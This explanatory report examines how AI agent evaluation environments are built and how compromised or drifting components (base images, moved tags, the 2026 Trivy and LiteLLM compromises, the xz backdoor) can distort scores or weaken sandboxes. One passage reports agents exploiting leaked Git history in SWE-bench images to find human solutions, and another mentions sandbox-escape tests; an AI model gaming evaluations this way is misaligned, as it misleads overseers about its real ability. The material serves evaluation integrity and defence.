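# Provenance and integrity of the environments AI agents are evaluated and run in

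## What an agent's environment is made of

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files and operate other software over many steps. Companies, academic researchers and government institutes test agents by giving them tasks inside an environment. The environment is everything the agent runs in during a task, including its files, installed software, tools, network access and the services it can reach. Almost nobody writes an environment from scratch. People start with a copy of an operating system that someone else publishes, add compilers and software packages from public servers, and run the result on sandbox software that another group maintains. Many evaluations share the same parts, and developers train agents in environments built the same way.

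If one of these parts changes, through an attack or by accident, an agent may fail a task it could have done, pass one it could not, or reach systems its operators thought they had closed off. The final score can look ordinary in all of these cases. Engineers approach the problem through provenance and integrity. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and how it was built. Integrity means that a component is what it should be and that nobody has altered it.

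### One coding task from start to score

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, is a good example because its build scripts are public. It consists of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task comes from a real pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that addressed a reported problem and also changed the project's tests. The agent receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the pull request, and has to solve the problem. A subset, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks that passed a review by human software developers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the subset on new models, now labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the share of faulty tasks at 5–10%.

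For each task, such as django-13371 from the web framework Django, SWE-bench stores the commit (the saved state of the code) from which the agent starts, the problem report, the developers' fix, and two lists of tests. The agent should not see the fix. Tests on the "fail-to-pass" list fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. Tests on the "pass-to-pass" list pass both before and after the fix, and catch a repair that breaks something else.

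The harness is the software that starts the environment, runs the agent and collects the result. It first needs the image for this task, which is a packaged, layered snapshot of a file system. This image holds Ubuntu Linux, Python, the packages that Django depends on and Django itself at the right commit. The harness uses the image to start a container, an isolated running copy. A container shares the operating-system kernel of the machine it runs on, so it starts quickly and needs few enough resources that many can run at once. A virtual machine boots its own kernel on simulated hardware, which takes more time and memory but puts a stronger barrier between the software inside and the host. The choice usually depends on startup speed and how many copies can run at once. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop, uses containers because about 15 of them fit on a server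 with 16 GB of memory and each starts in under 20 seconds.

In Epoch AI's runs, the agent has one tool for shell commands, others for viewing and editing files, and no network access. The model itself runs outside the container. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of tools from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. After the opening prompt, the agent therefore gets its information about the task through the environment, such as an error message from the installed Python or the output of a trial run of the tests.

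When the agent has finished, its work goes to the grader, the code that decides whether the agent completed the task. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* gives the order of events: prepare the image, apply the agent's patch (a file that lists its changes to the code), run the project's tests, grade, report. The source code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* fills in the detail. The harness starts a container from the task's image, applies the patch, runs a test script and saves what the script prints. The grader reads that log and not the patch. It marks the task as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test has passed and no pass-to-pass test has failed. (Some other evaluations grade inside the very container where the agent worked, which brings problems of its own.)

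A score is thus a summary of text that a test program printed inside a container. That text depends on the agent's patch, but also on the version of Python, the test program and every installed package, and SWE-bench's maintainers have had to write rules for cases where the environment fails. For a handful of JavaScript projects, the grader counts a test as passed if the log does not list it as failed. With that rule alone, a patch would pass every test if the test suite never started, for example because a browser would not launch, so the grader now rejects logs with no sign that the tests ran. The grader can still fail a correct patch because of a broken environment. When a log suggests such a problem, for example a lack of memory, the harness flags a likely infrastructure failure but still counts the task as unresolved, which lowers the model's score.

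### How the image comes together

A Dockerfile is a text file of instructions for building an image with Docker, the most common container software. Each instruction that changes the file system adds a layer, and the finished image is the stack of these layers. *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025), by LogicStar, a company that develops coding agents, explains how a running container uses the layers. When a program reads a file, it gets the copy in the topmost layer that has one. Anything the program changes goes into a thin writable layer on top, so the image stays the same. Images that begin with the same layers can share them. The lowest shared image, on which many others are built, is the base image.

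SWE-bench builds its images in three stages. The base stage starts from the Ubuntu Linux 22.04 image and adds system packages and conda, which installs Python and its packages. The environment stage adds the Python version and outside packages that a group of tasks needs. The instance stage adds one project's code at one commit. SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* mentions about 60 environment images, and LogicStar counts 63 distinct environment layers beneath the 500 tasks of the Verified subset. Tasks are spread very unevenly over the environment images. Epoch AI, which analyzed the build scripts to publish ready-made images, found that 850 of the full benchmark's 2,294 tasks come from Django and use only 12 environment images, an average of about 71 tasks per image.

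The scripts for django-13371 show what the build brings in from outside.

| Stage | What the build fetches | How the script specifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ubuntu | release number, 22.04 |
| Base | system packages, through the installer apt | name |
| Base | the conda installer | version number in the file name |
| Environment | Python, through conda | version 3.6, no exact release |
| Environment | Python packages from PyPI | minimum version, such as "asgiref 3.3.2 or later" |
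| Instance | the Django code, with Git | exact commit hash |

Only the commit hash fixes the exact contents. Git computes it from the code and its history, so different code would have a different hash. The other entries are names or ranges, and what they refer to can change over time. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, may offer a newer asgiref next month, and the build will install it. Epoch AI notes that two people who build from the same Dockerfile at different times may get different images, and that the build fails if a needed version disappears from its server. One has to measure how often an old build still works. LogicStar advises anyone who builds the 500 images at home to "pray all dependencies were pinned", meaning fixed to exact versions.

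For many tasks from Matplotlib, a plotting library also among the 12 projects, the original scripts upgrade all system packages at the instance stage and then install image, video and typesetting software, which adds a layer of about 1.9 GB. Two Matplotlib tasks can therefore start from the same base image and still end up with different system libraries if they are built a week apart.

The toolchain that produces an environment (compilers, package managers, build services and scanners) can also differ from task to task. Epoch AI's engineer discovered this when a single setting, meant to turn off the cache of pip, Python's package installer, in all images, crashed some builds. The base image contained a recent pip, but conda had installed a second one to match each task's Python. A Django task from 2015 ran on Python 3.5 with pip 10, which could not handle the setting. Finding the cause took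 a day. If the old pip had accepted the setting and done something else without an error, the difference would have gone into the images and probably stayed there.

Agents may also install software while they work. In *FDE-Bench*, Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test agents on 136 tasks of configuring and deploying applications, and let them reach public package registries through a proxy that logs every request. They fix their base images by version number and rerun their reference solutions before an evaluation to check for changes in the registries. This catches changes that break a reference solution, but it can miss changes that only make a task easier or harder. An operator who does not want machines to contact the public registries can set up a package mirror, an internal server that supplies packages instead. Every environment behind the mirror then gets whatever copy the mirror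 holds.

### Names and contents

An image registry is a server that stores and distributes images, much as PyPI does for Python packages. Epoch AI set one up because it runs evaluations on temporary cloud machines, each of which would otherwise have to build every image from scratch. The public registry holds 2,290 images for ordinary x86-64 processors, and four tasks failed to build. Epoch AI also shrank the collection from 684 to 67 GiB, mostly by making better use of shared layers. For example, the project's Git history took up 291 of the 330 MB in the instance layer of django-13371. Moving the code download to the environment stage, where many Django tasks share it, reduced the instance layer to 40 MB. The drawback is that more of each image now sits in layers that many tasks share.

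Others use the same registry. In a guide to running SWE-bench on its machines, the cloud provider CoreWeave fetches Epoch AI's images by name, with the tag "latest". A tag is a readable name for an image or release, and its owner can point it at different contents. Google Cloud's *Container concepts* explains that if someone uploads a second image under an existing tag, the tag moves to the new image and the old one is left without it, unless the registry forbids this. The tag "latest" does not guarantee the newest version, because it is only the default when the uploader specifies no tag.

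Unlike a tag, a digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies one exact set of contents, so a change to any file in the image produces a new digest. Google Cloud concludes that a security scan's result holds only for the image scanned, and that a matching tag does not prove the image in use is the same one. Benchmark scores have the same limitation, since two laboratories that both report results on the "latest" tag may have run different software. When Epoch AI announced its registry, "latest" was the only tag its images had.

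SWE-bench's own harness also identifies images by name. It takes the name from the task's record and uses any image with that name on the local disk, however old. If there is none, it downloads the image, by default from the public registry Docker Hub, according to SWE-bench's *swebench 5.0.2* (2026). For each run, the harness also writes a small file with the dataset's name, the portion used, the source of the tasks and the time. The file has no field for an image digest, so a reader cannot later learn from it which image contents produced a score.

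The commit hash fixes the project's code in a SWE-bench image, but the rest of the environment differs from the one the developers used. A Django problem from 2015, for example, runs on an Ubuntu release from 2022, with packages that the installer chose on the day of the build. Many users still assume that downloading the image guarantees the original environment. *OptiMAS* (2026), which presents a system for tuning groups of agents, fetches the image for each task and concludes that the agent works in an environment "identical to the one used by human developers". The difference will often be harmless, but downloading the image does not show whether it is harmless for a given task.

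### Provenance, integrity, reproducibility and harmlessness

Discussions of trustworthy software often conflate four properties: provenance, integrity, reproducibility and harmlessness. A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source, instructions and build environment and get bit-for-bit identical output. A component is harmless if it contains nothing that would distort an evaluation, weaken a sandbox or corrupt training. An image can have all of the other three properties without being harmless.

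Suppose the maintainer of a popular package adds damaging code to the next release and publishes it under their own name. The release's origin is on record, every copy matches the published hash, and anyone who rebuilds the package from source gets the identical file, including the damaging code. An image containing this package can have faultless records and still harm whoever runs it. Conversely, an image that a student built by hand and shared without notes may be safe, though other people have little reason to rely on it.

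The other three properties do not guarantee one another either. A digest can prove that a download matches the original, but not who made the original. An accurate account of how an image was built is of little use if a third party later replaced the image. A build that nobody can repeat may still be honest work, as most SWE-bench images presumably are, but reproducibility lets outsiders check the builder. Epoch AI wanted its smaller images to have the same contents as the originals, and its engineer kept the changes simple to be confident that they did. Rebuilding the images and comparing them bit for bit could not have settled the question, because the original scripts do not give the same output every time.

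SWE-bench also shows that an intact image can do harm without an attacker. Its images include the project's Git history so that an agent can consult earlier versions, as a human developer would. In some images the history continued past the date of the task, so an agent could in principle find the human solution there. Epoch AI noticed this while building its own registry but kept the history, because it wanted to match what the original scripts produce and thought models of the time were unlikely to exploit the flaw. By September 2025, LogicStar was reporting that agents had exploited it. Epoch AI now deletes the later history whenever it starts a container. A digest check would have passed these images throughout, because they had not been altered.

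### What is at stake

Leaked solutions raise scores, and missing or mismatched packages lower them. Both damage evaluation validity, the extent to which a score reflects the ability or behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, concludes from earlier audits of agent benchmarks that evaluators have to check validity rather than assume it, and that scores vary with the set-up of the evaluation. Developers already work around the faults they know of. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, in some cases because the project's code does not fit the packages specified for it. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that the 16 tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and in practice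 by far less. But these faults were noticed because they made tests fail, so the exclusions do not cover tasks whose environments have changed in ways that leave the tests running.

The other concern is containment integrity, the extent to which a sandbox enforces the limits its operator believes are in place. UK AISI divides those limits into three kinds: which tools the model may use, whether it can break out to the host machine, and what it can reach over the network. When it released its toolkit, the institute worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, but it also runs tests in which the agent's task is to escape, and it provides virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Containment depends on parts outside the image, especially the container software and the host's kernel. It can fail while the score stays accurate, and a secure sandbox can still run an image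 that contains leaked answers. Epoch AI blocks network access to stop models from cheating, which also limits the damage an agent could do.

An evaluator who runs django-13371 with the default settings takes all of the following on trust:

- the version of Ubuntu behind the name ubuntu:22.04, and the packages that apt, conda and PyPI delivered on the day of the build;
- the machine and the toolchain that built the image;
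- everyone with the right to upload to the registry and move a tag, and any older copy of the image on the evaluator's own disk;
- the dataset, which supplies the image name, the test script and the lists of tests, and which the harness loads by name;
- the harness, which in the version of August 2026 depends on 16 other packages and sets a version limit for only one of them;
- the container software, the host's kernel and the network rules;
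- the harness's stored results, since SWE-bench files them by run name and task alone, and a new patch under an old run name gets the old patch's grade.

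## How one compromised component reaches many environments

If one of these parts changes, the damage depends largely on where it sits. An altered base image can be used by thousands of tasks, while a bad package that one agent downloads during one task may be deleted along with the container. The table lists six points of entry, which are the same for accidents and attacks.

| Where the change enters | Who inherits it | When it takes effect | What trace it leaves |
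|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | every image built on it, and images built on those | whenever a container starts, until someone rebuilds the image | the altered layers' digests, which all descendants share |
| Package installed at build time | images built while the altered version was on offer | during the build, and in every container started from the image | a version number in the image's package list and in the build log |
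| Package installed during a run | that run, or every run behind a mirror that holds a copy | in the middle of a task | the logs of a proxy or mirror; often nothing after the container is gone |
| Compiler or build service | everything it builds from then on | when the resulting program runs | nothing in the source code; at most a difference from a copy built elsewhere |
| Scanner or other pipeline tool | the machines that run it, and whatever their credentials can change | at the next pipeline run | the tool's version and network logs, but perhaps nothing in the image |
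| Tag moved to new contents | anyone who downloads by name after the move | at the next download | a new digest under an old name |

### Base images

A derived image keeps the layers of its base as they were when it was built. If the publisher later repairs the base, existing derived images keep the fault until someone rebuilds them. In SWE-bench's three-stage build, every task's image would inherit a fault in the base stage.

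A developer using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include, for two years before adding a backdoor to it. The backdoor would have let the holder of a particular key into machines running an SSH server, the usual software for remote login. By the time the public learned of it in March 2024, Debian, Fedora and openSUSE had distributed packages that contained it, and people had built container images from those packages.

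More than a year later, some of these images were still available. *Persistent Risk* (2025), from Binarly, a security company that analyzes compiled software, reports 12 Debian images on Docker Hub containing the backdoor. Binarly then looked for images that other people had built on these 12. This was difficult because Docker offers no index of the images built on a given base image, and Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories. Binarly instead checked a list of repositories likely to use Debian, compiled partly by hand and partly from web searches. It found 24 more entries, for a total of more than 35 images. This total includes the original 12, although some coverage counted 35 in addition to them. In four cases the affected tag was the newest one in its repository. The affected images include images for running build jobs and a collection of security tools.

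The full number of affected images is unknown. Binarly stopped at the second generation, although other images could have been built from any of the derived ones. It also examined only Debian images, because Debian keeps its old images on Docker Hub.

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, and they declined. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* quotes Tianon Gravi's reasons for leaving them up, which were that the possible attacks were "wafer thin", that the images were very old, and that they came from Debian's development branches, which nobody should have used in production even when they were new. In a mailing-list thread at Debian (2025), the project's cloud team replied to a report about the images that it did not maintain them and could not help, and gave the address of the people who did. Binarly partly agrees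 with Gravi, since an attacker would need the key, network access to the container and a running SSH server inside it, but it still considers leaving the images publicly available a significant risk.

Gravi's argument is convincing for most agent evaluations. A container for a coding task has little reason to run an SSH server, and in Epoch AI's set-up it has no network access. But the images would have lasted just as long with a fault that did matter to an evaluation, such as a library that gives slightly wrong results. A digest check would not have revealed that fault, just as it does not reveal the leaked solutions in SWE-bench's images.

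### From a scanner to a package to a supplier

Many software projects have a build pipeline, a series of programs that automatically test, build and publish each new version. These pipelines commonly include Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks images and code for known vulnerabilities. In March 2026 attackers published altered versions of Trivy. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) identifies the attackers as TeamPCP, which it describes as a criminal organization that compromises widely used developer and security tools.

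Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attackers first got into Trivy's systems in late February. Aqua Security disclosed the intrusion on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. On March 19 the attackers used the credentials that still worked to publish a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub's build service, and all seven tags of another that installs it. Pipelines that referred to the add-ons by tag ran the altered code the next time they started. The real scan still ran afterward, so the pipelines seemed to finish normally.

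A scanner normally adds nothing to the image it inspects, so an image from an affected pipeline could be clean, and inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. The attackers collected the credentials that a pipeline uses on the build machine to log in to cloud services, code repositories and package registries. Someone who holds a project's publishing credentials can alter its releases, even if the project has nothing to do with scanning.

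The European Commission was among the victims. It received a compromised version of Trivy through normal software updates, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. The attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on March 19, and the Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. By then the attackers had copied about 92 GB of compressed data relating to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. They did not change any of the websites or take them offline.

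LiteLLM's pipeline also used Trivy. LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models, and TechInformed puts its downloads at nearly 95 million a month. On March 24 two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the project believes the compromise began with Trivy, and that someone apparently uploaded the two versions directly, bypassing the normal release process. The security firm CloudSEK instead said that the altered build had published them. When The Hacker News (2026) asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK said that the accounts covered different stages of one attack. This is consistent with an advisory from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, which says that Trivy exposed a publishing token that the attackers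 then used to upload the releases.

Anyone who built an image during those 40 minutes without pinning LiteLLM's version may have installed one of the two malicious versions in it, and PyPI's later removal of the package did not change the image. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could also have received it as a dependency of another package. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, lists several packages that could have pulled it in, including OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. According to The Hacker News, the malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even if the program did not use LiteLLM. In an image for a Python benchmark, running the test program whose output the grader reads would therefore have run the malicious code too. Users of LiteLLM's own Docker image were not affected because that image pins its dependencies.

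One confirmed victim was Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about that claim. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed how several AI companies select and label their training data, and that some of them were investigating.

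Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* lists benchmarks and evaluation environments among the company's products, along with data. According to Epoch AI, Mercor created APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, set in 33 simulated workplaces. The reports on the breach do not mention changes to any of these environments. Theft alone could still affect scores, because a model that later trains on leaked tasks and solutions will do better on them, even if the environment's files are unchanged. It is not known whether the stolen data included such material. A fault at a supplier of environments could also affect training, since Epoch AI found that AI developers use the same kinds of environments to train models.

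Estimates of the campaign's total reach are much less certain than these cases. CloudSEK obtained a dataset based on roughly 434,000 files the attackers had captured, and linked the files to more than 2,500 organizations. It told The Hacker News that this is not a count of victims, because although the files were taken, a company's name in the dataset does not prove that anyone used its credentials. CloudSEK would not say whether any of the organizations disputed being listed. SOCRadar, which analyzed the same records, found that 95% of the organizations appeared in them before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. If that is right, the scanner exposed far more organizations than the package did. However, the files come from build pipelines, so the dataset may miss people who installed LiteLLM on their own computers.

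### Packages that nobody chose

LiteLLM is one package among thousands. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measured how many packages a complete AI system might depend on. The researchers listed the jobs software does in such a system, from collecting data to serving the trained model, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, confirmed its use in production. This left 48 projects, each of which they pinned to a specific version.

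The 48 projects name 4,664 packages as direct dependencies, an average of about 97 each. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, so operators who select these projects also bring in nearly four times as much code that they did not select themselves.

These figures describe a reference stack, and a single evaluation environment would contain only part of it. They also undercount the stack's dependencies, because Cesarano and Monperrus counted only direct dependencies for C and C++ projects and left out anything that a package manager does not list, such as graphics drivers. The number of packages shows how many places there are to check, but it indicates little about how likely any one of them is to be compromised. Shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, accounts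 for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines and for most of the indirect dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that one compromised component in this infrastructure can affect every stage of an AI system, and they cite LiteLLM as an example.

Two runs from the same image can differ if the agent installs packages during the task. If an agent had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version at 11:00 UTC on March 24, it would probably have received a malicious release, while a second run that evening would have received a clean one. After deleting both containers, the operator could have explained the difference only from a record kept outside them, such as the proxy log in *FDE-Bench*.

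A package mirror can shorten or lengthen the exposure. If it blocks very new releases, the public registry may remove a bad version before any agent can install it. The FBI recommends a minimum age, such as seven days, and the malicious LiteLLM versions were on PyPI for less than an hour. But a mirror that copied them in that time could have kept supplying them after PyPI withdrew them. A compromise of the mirror, such as the one at OpenAI, can reach every environment that depends on it.

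### Tags that point to new contents

The attackers behind the Trivy compromise also had access to Aqua Security's account on Docker Hub. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how they uploaded malicious images and pointed the tag "latest" at them. Aqua Security removed the first batch within hours, but the attackers moved "latest" again the next morning and uploaded two more versions on March 22. Because they used valid credentials, Docker Hub could not distinguish their uploads from the company's own. According to Docker, another vulnerability scanner would have had no reason to flag the images.

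A month later the same thing happened to KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx that looks for mistakes in configuration files. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that on April 22 someone logged in with valid Checkmarx credentials, replaced the images behind five existing tags, including "latest", and added two new tags. The altered scanner still worked, but it also sent its results to the attackers. These results often include passwords and details of internal networks from the files KICS reads.

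This time Docker noticed quickly, because its monitoring of the repository triggered a review of the new image within about half an hour. Checkmarx had published no matching source code release, and the image's build record named a different source repository, which someone had created only the day before. Docker quarantined the images and restored the version from March 3. The repository had more than five million lifetime downloads, according to Sophos, which shows how popular KICS is but not how many people the attack reached. Docker found that only a small number of users had pulled the malicious images.

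Security companies disagreed about who was responsible. Sophos had no evidence connecting the April attack with the Trivy campaign. Microsoft (2026) treated the KICS images as an expansion of that campaign, and the FBI's July notice lists KICS among the tools that TeamPCP modified. However, TeamPCP had already compromised another KICS component in March, and it is unclear which incident the notice refers to. Checkmarx said that intruders had used credentials from the Trivy attack to access its code repositories and publish malicious files.

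A moved tag affects only people who download after the move, so someone with an older copy on disk keeps the old contents, perhaps only by luck. After the publisher restores the tag, bad copies can remain on local disks and in mirrors, and Docker advised users to search for them by digest. SWE-bench's harness, for example, would keep using such a copy.

An evaluator who knows when an image was built or downloaded can compare that date with the periods when the altered components were available.

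| Component | Period of exposure in 2026 (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | March 19, 18:22 to 21:42 |
| GitHub add-on that runs Trivy | March 19, 17:43, to March 20, 05:40 |
| GitHub add-on that installs Trivy | March 19, 17:43 to 21:44 |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | March 19, 18:24, to March 23, 01:36, with different tags at different times |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 24, from 10:39 for about 40 minutes; LiteLLM advises checking installations up to 16:00 |
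| KICS images on Docker Hub | April 22, from about 12:35; Docker's review began within about half an hour |

The comparison requires recorded dates. SWE-bench's run record includes the time of the evaluation, but the image may have been built months earlier.

### Compilers and build services

A build service turns source code into the files that users download. An attacker who controls it can tamper with the published program without changing the source code. As part of the Trivy attack, the attackers used an automated account to start the project's own release process and publish version 0.69.4. Aqua Security says its commercial products were not affected because it builds them on separate systems and adopts open-source releases only after a delay and a security review.

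Comparing the published files with the source can reveal such a change. After the attack, LiteLLM did this for 20 earlier releases on PyPI and 20 Docker images. It computed the digest of each, searched for known signs of the malware and compared the contents with the matching commit. All 40 passed. The method suits Python packages because they consist largely of readable source code. A compiled program can't be compared directly with its source, so the checker has to compile the source again and compare the result with the published program, which requires trusting the compiler.

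*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the 1984 Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, explains why this trust may be misplaced. A compiler is a program, and an earlier version of the same compiler usually builds it. Thompson imagined a compiler with two hidden changes. One adds a secret way in whenever the compiler builds the program that checks users' passwords. The other adds both changes whenever the compiler builds a new version of itself. After the altered compiler has built one new version, an attacker can delete the changes from the source code. Compilers built from the clean source will still contain both changes, because each version adds them to the next.

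Anyone who reads the source code of the password program and the compiler will find nothing wrong with either. Rebuilding both does not help, because the only compiler available is the altered one. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same is true of other programs that process programs, and of the instructions built into a processor, where a change would be even harder to find.

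This is an extreme case, and none of the 2026 incidents came close to it. The attackers stole credentials and published altered files, which investigators could identify by digest within days. A change of Thompson's kind would be much harder to make and keep working, since it has to recognize the right programs even after their developers have rewritten them. A second compiler with a separate history would also make it easier to detect. But his argument limits what inspection can prove. An evaluator could read a benchmark's Dockerfile, the source of every package and all the tests, and would still depend on the compilers that produced the Python interpreter and the system libraries in the image.

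### What the attackers wanted

In almost all of these cases the attackers wanted credentials and data. The FBI says TeamPCP stole cloud keys and other login details, published the names of victims and threatened to release what it had taken. The FBI expects associated groups to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. The malicious LiteLLM versions collected cloud and SSH keys, database passwords and similar secrets. The exception is the xz backdoor, which offered a way into other people's machines. Nobody has established what its author meant to do there.

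In agent evaluations, the main risk lies outside the container where the agent works. An isolated task container without network access holds few secrets and cannot send them anywhere. The build machine and the harness hold many more. The harness usually needs a key to call the model, and The Hacker News reports that the malicious code in LiteLLM read the environment variables where programs commonly store OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

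None of the incident reports from Aqua Security, LiteLLM, Docker, CERT-EU, Binarly and the FBI mentions a changed agent score. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the investigators were looking for stolen data and none of them describes rerunning an evaluation. Thieves also have good reason to leave results alone, since a failing scanner or a sudden drop in a benchmark score would prompt someone to investigate. But these attackers often had enough access to change results. They replaced programs inside images that other people ran automatically, and the replacements in the KICS images still produced the output users expected.

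## How a changed environment alters evaluation scores

Nobody has reported that the attacks of 2026 changed an agent's score, but accidental faults have repeatedly changed scores, and in several cases engineers measured the change. Those measurements are the best available guide to how a compromised component could affect an evaluation.

### From fault to score

A fault can make the grader reject correct work. For example, if an image lacks a library that the tests import, the tests fail whatever the agent has written. A fault can also make the grader accept wrong work, such as when the program that reads the test log misses a failure because the test's name runs over two lines. In both cases the agent does the same work as it would in a sound environment, so an evaluator who has kept the agent's patches can correct the score by fixing the fault and grading them again.

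Other faults change what the agent does. A newer version of a package may give clearer error messages, which make a task easier, or lack a function that the agent expects, which makes it harder. A lower memory limit can kill a trial run of the tests, and a slower disk uses up more of the agent's time. The environment may also contain a solution that the agent can copy. For all these faults, the evaluator has to run the agent again instead of just regrading the saved patches, because the agent might have written different ones in a sound environment.

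A container that does not start leaves an error message, so someone can repair it. Other faults leave a run that looks complete and a score that is somewhat off. Whether a fault goes unnoticed depends partly on whether anyone reads the logs. Tareen's *Docker Image Hardening for AI Benchmarks* describes an evaluation in which agents spent hours on a group of tasks and produced nothing. The containers had been broken from the start, but the engineers first thought the tasks were slow or difficult. When they tested every image before the next run, about 12% of the tasks failed the check.

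An evaluator who finds broken tasks still has to decide how to count them. Suppose 12% of tasks are broken and the agent solves 60% of the rest. The score is 52.8% if the broken tasks count as failures and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out, but the 60% is then a score on a smaller benchmark than the one other people use. Published scores on SWE-bench Verified have this problem because OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI each left out a different number of tasks.

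### A worked example

Silent faults are hard to spot because scores also vary by chance. Suppose a model correctly solves 60% of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, with the same rate in Django as in the other 11 projects. Suppose also that a faulty package in the Django images makes the grader reject 10% of correct Django solutions but doesn't affect the other projects.

Django accounts for 850 tasks. The model solves about 510 of them, and the grader rejects 51 of those solutions. The score falls by

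850/2,294 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points, from 60% to 57.8%. Every container starts, and the model still passes more than half of the Django tasks, so nothing looks broken.

If each task is an independent trial with a 60% chance of success, the standard error of the score (the typical size of a chance error) is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 2,294), or about 1.0 point. The 2.2-point shift is roughly twice that. An evaluator who knew the true rate might find 57.8% suspicious, but the true rate is what the evaluation is meant to measure. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with the same share of Django tasks, the shift would still be 2.2 points, but the standard error would also be 2.2 points, so a single run could not distinguish the fault from chance.

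Measured variation between runs is similar in size. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

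Evaluators usually reduce chance errors by repeating the evaluation and averaging the scores.

| Runs averaged | Standard error (points) | Where the average falls 95% of the time | Shift from the fault (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 55.8–59.8% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 56.8–58.8% | 2.2 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 57.4–58.2% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 57.6–58.0% | 2.2 |

Chance errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The fault lowers the score every time. After 100 runs the evaluator has a very precise estimate of the wrong number. (The table simplifies. Real benchmarks contain tasks that a model almost always solves and others that it almost never does, so scores vary less between runs than the formula implies. Repeating a run also does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.)

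The shift matters less for deciding which of two models is better. If a second model truly solves 55% of the tasks and runs in the same faulty images, its score falls by 2.0 points, to 53.0%, and the measured gap between the models is 4.8 points instead of 5. If the two models are equally good, their scores fall by the same amount.

The error cancels in a comparison of two models only if both run in the same environment and the fault affects their solutions at the same rate. If one laboratory has sound images and another has the faulty ones, two equal models will appear to differ by 2.2 points. Equal models can also get different scores if the fault only affects solutions in a style that one of them uses more often. The error does not cancel when an evaluator compares a score with a fixed threshold, such as the ability level at which a developer has promised to add safeguards.

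### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the mismatch to how its machines enforced resource limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed it as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed the amount temporarily.

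To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The score was 6 points higher without a limit than with the strict one, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

An evaluator could not have predicted the changes in score from the error counts alone. Between the strict limit and three times the recommended resources, errors fell by 3.7 points but the score stayed within the noise, because most of the agents whose containers crashed had not been heading for a correct solution. Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided error had become a success, more than 2 points of that rise must have come from runs that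 would not have had an error under the tighter limit. With more memory, agents could install packages or run test suites that had been too large before.

One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others program the mathematics themselves with what is already installed, which needs much less memory. A memory limit can therefore favor one model over another, even when both run under the same limit.

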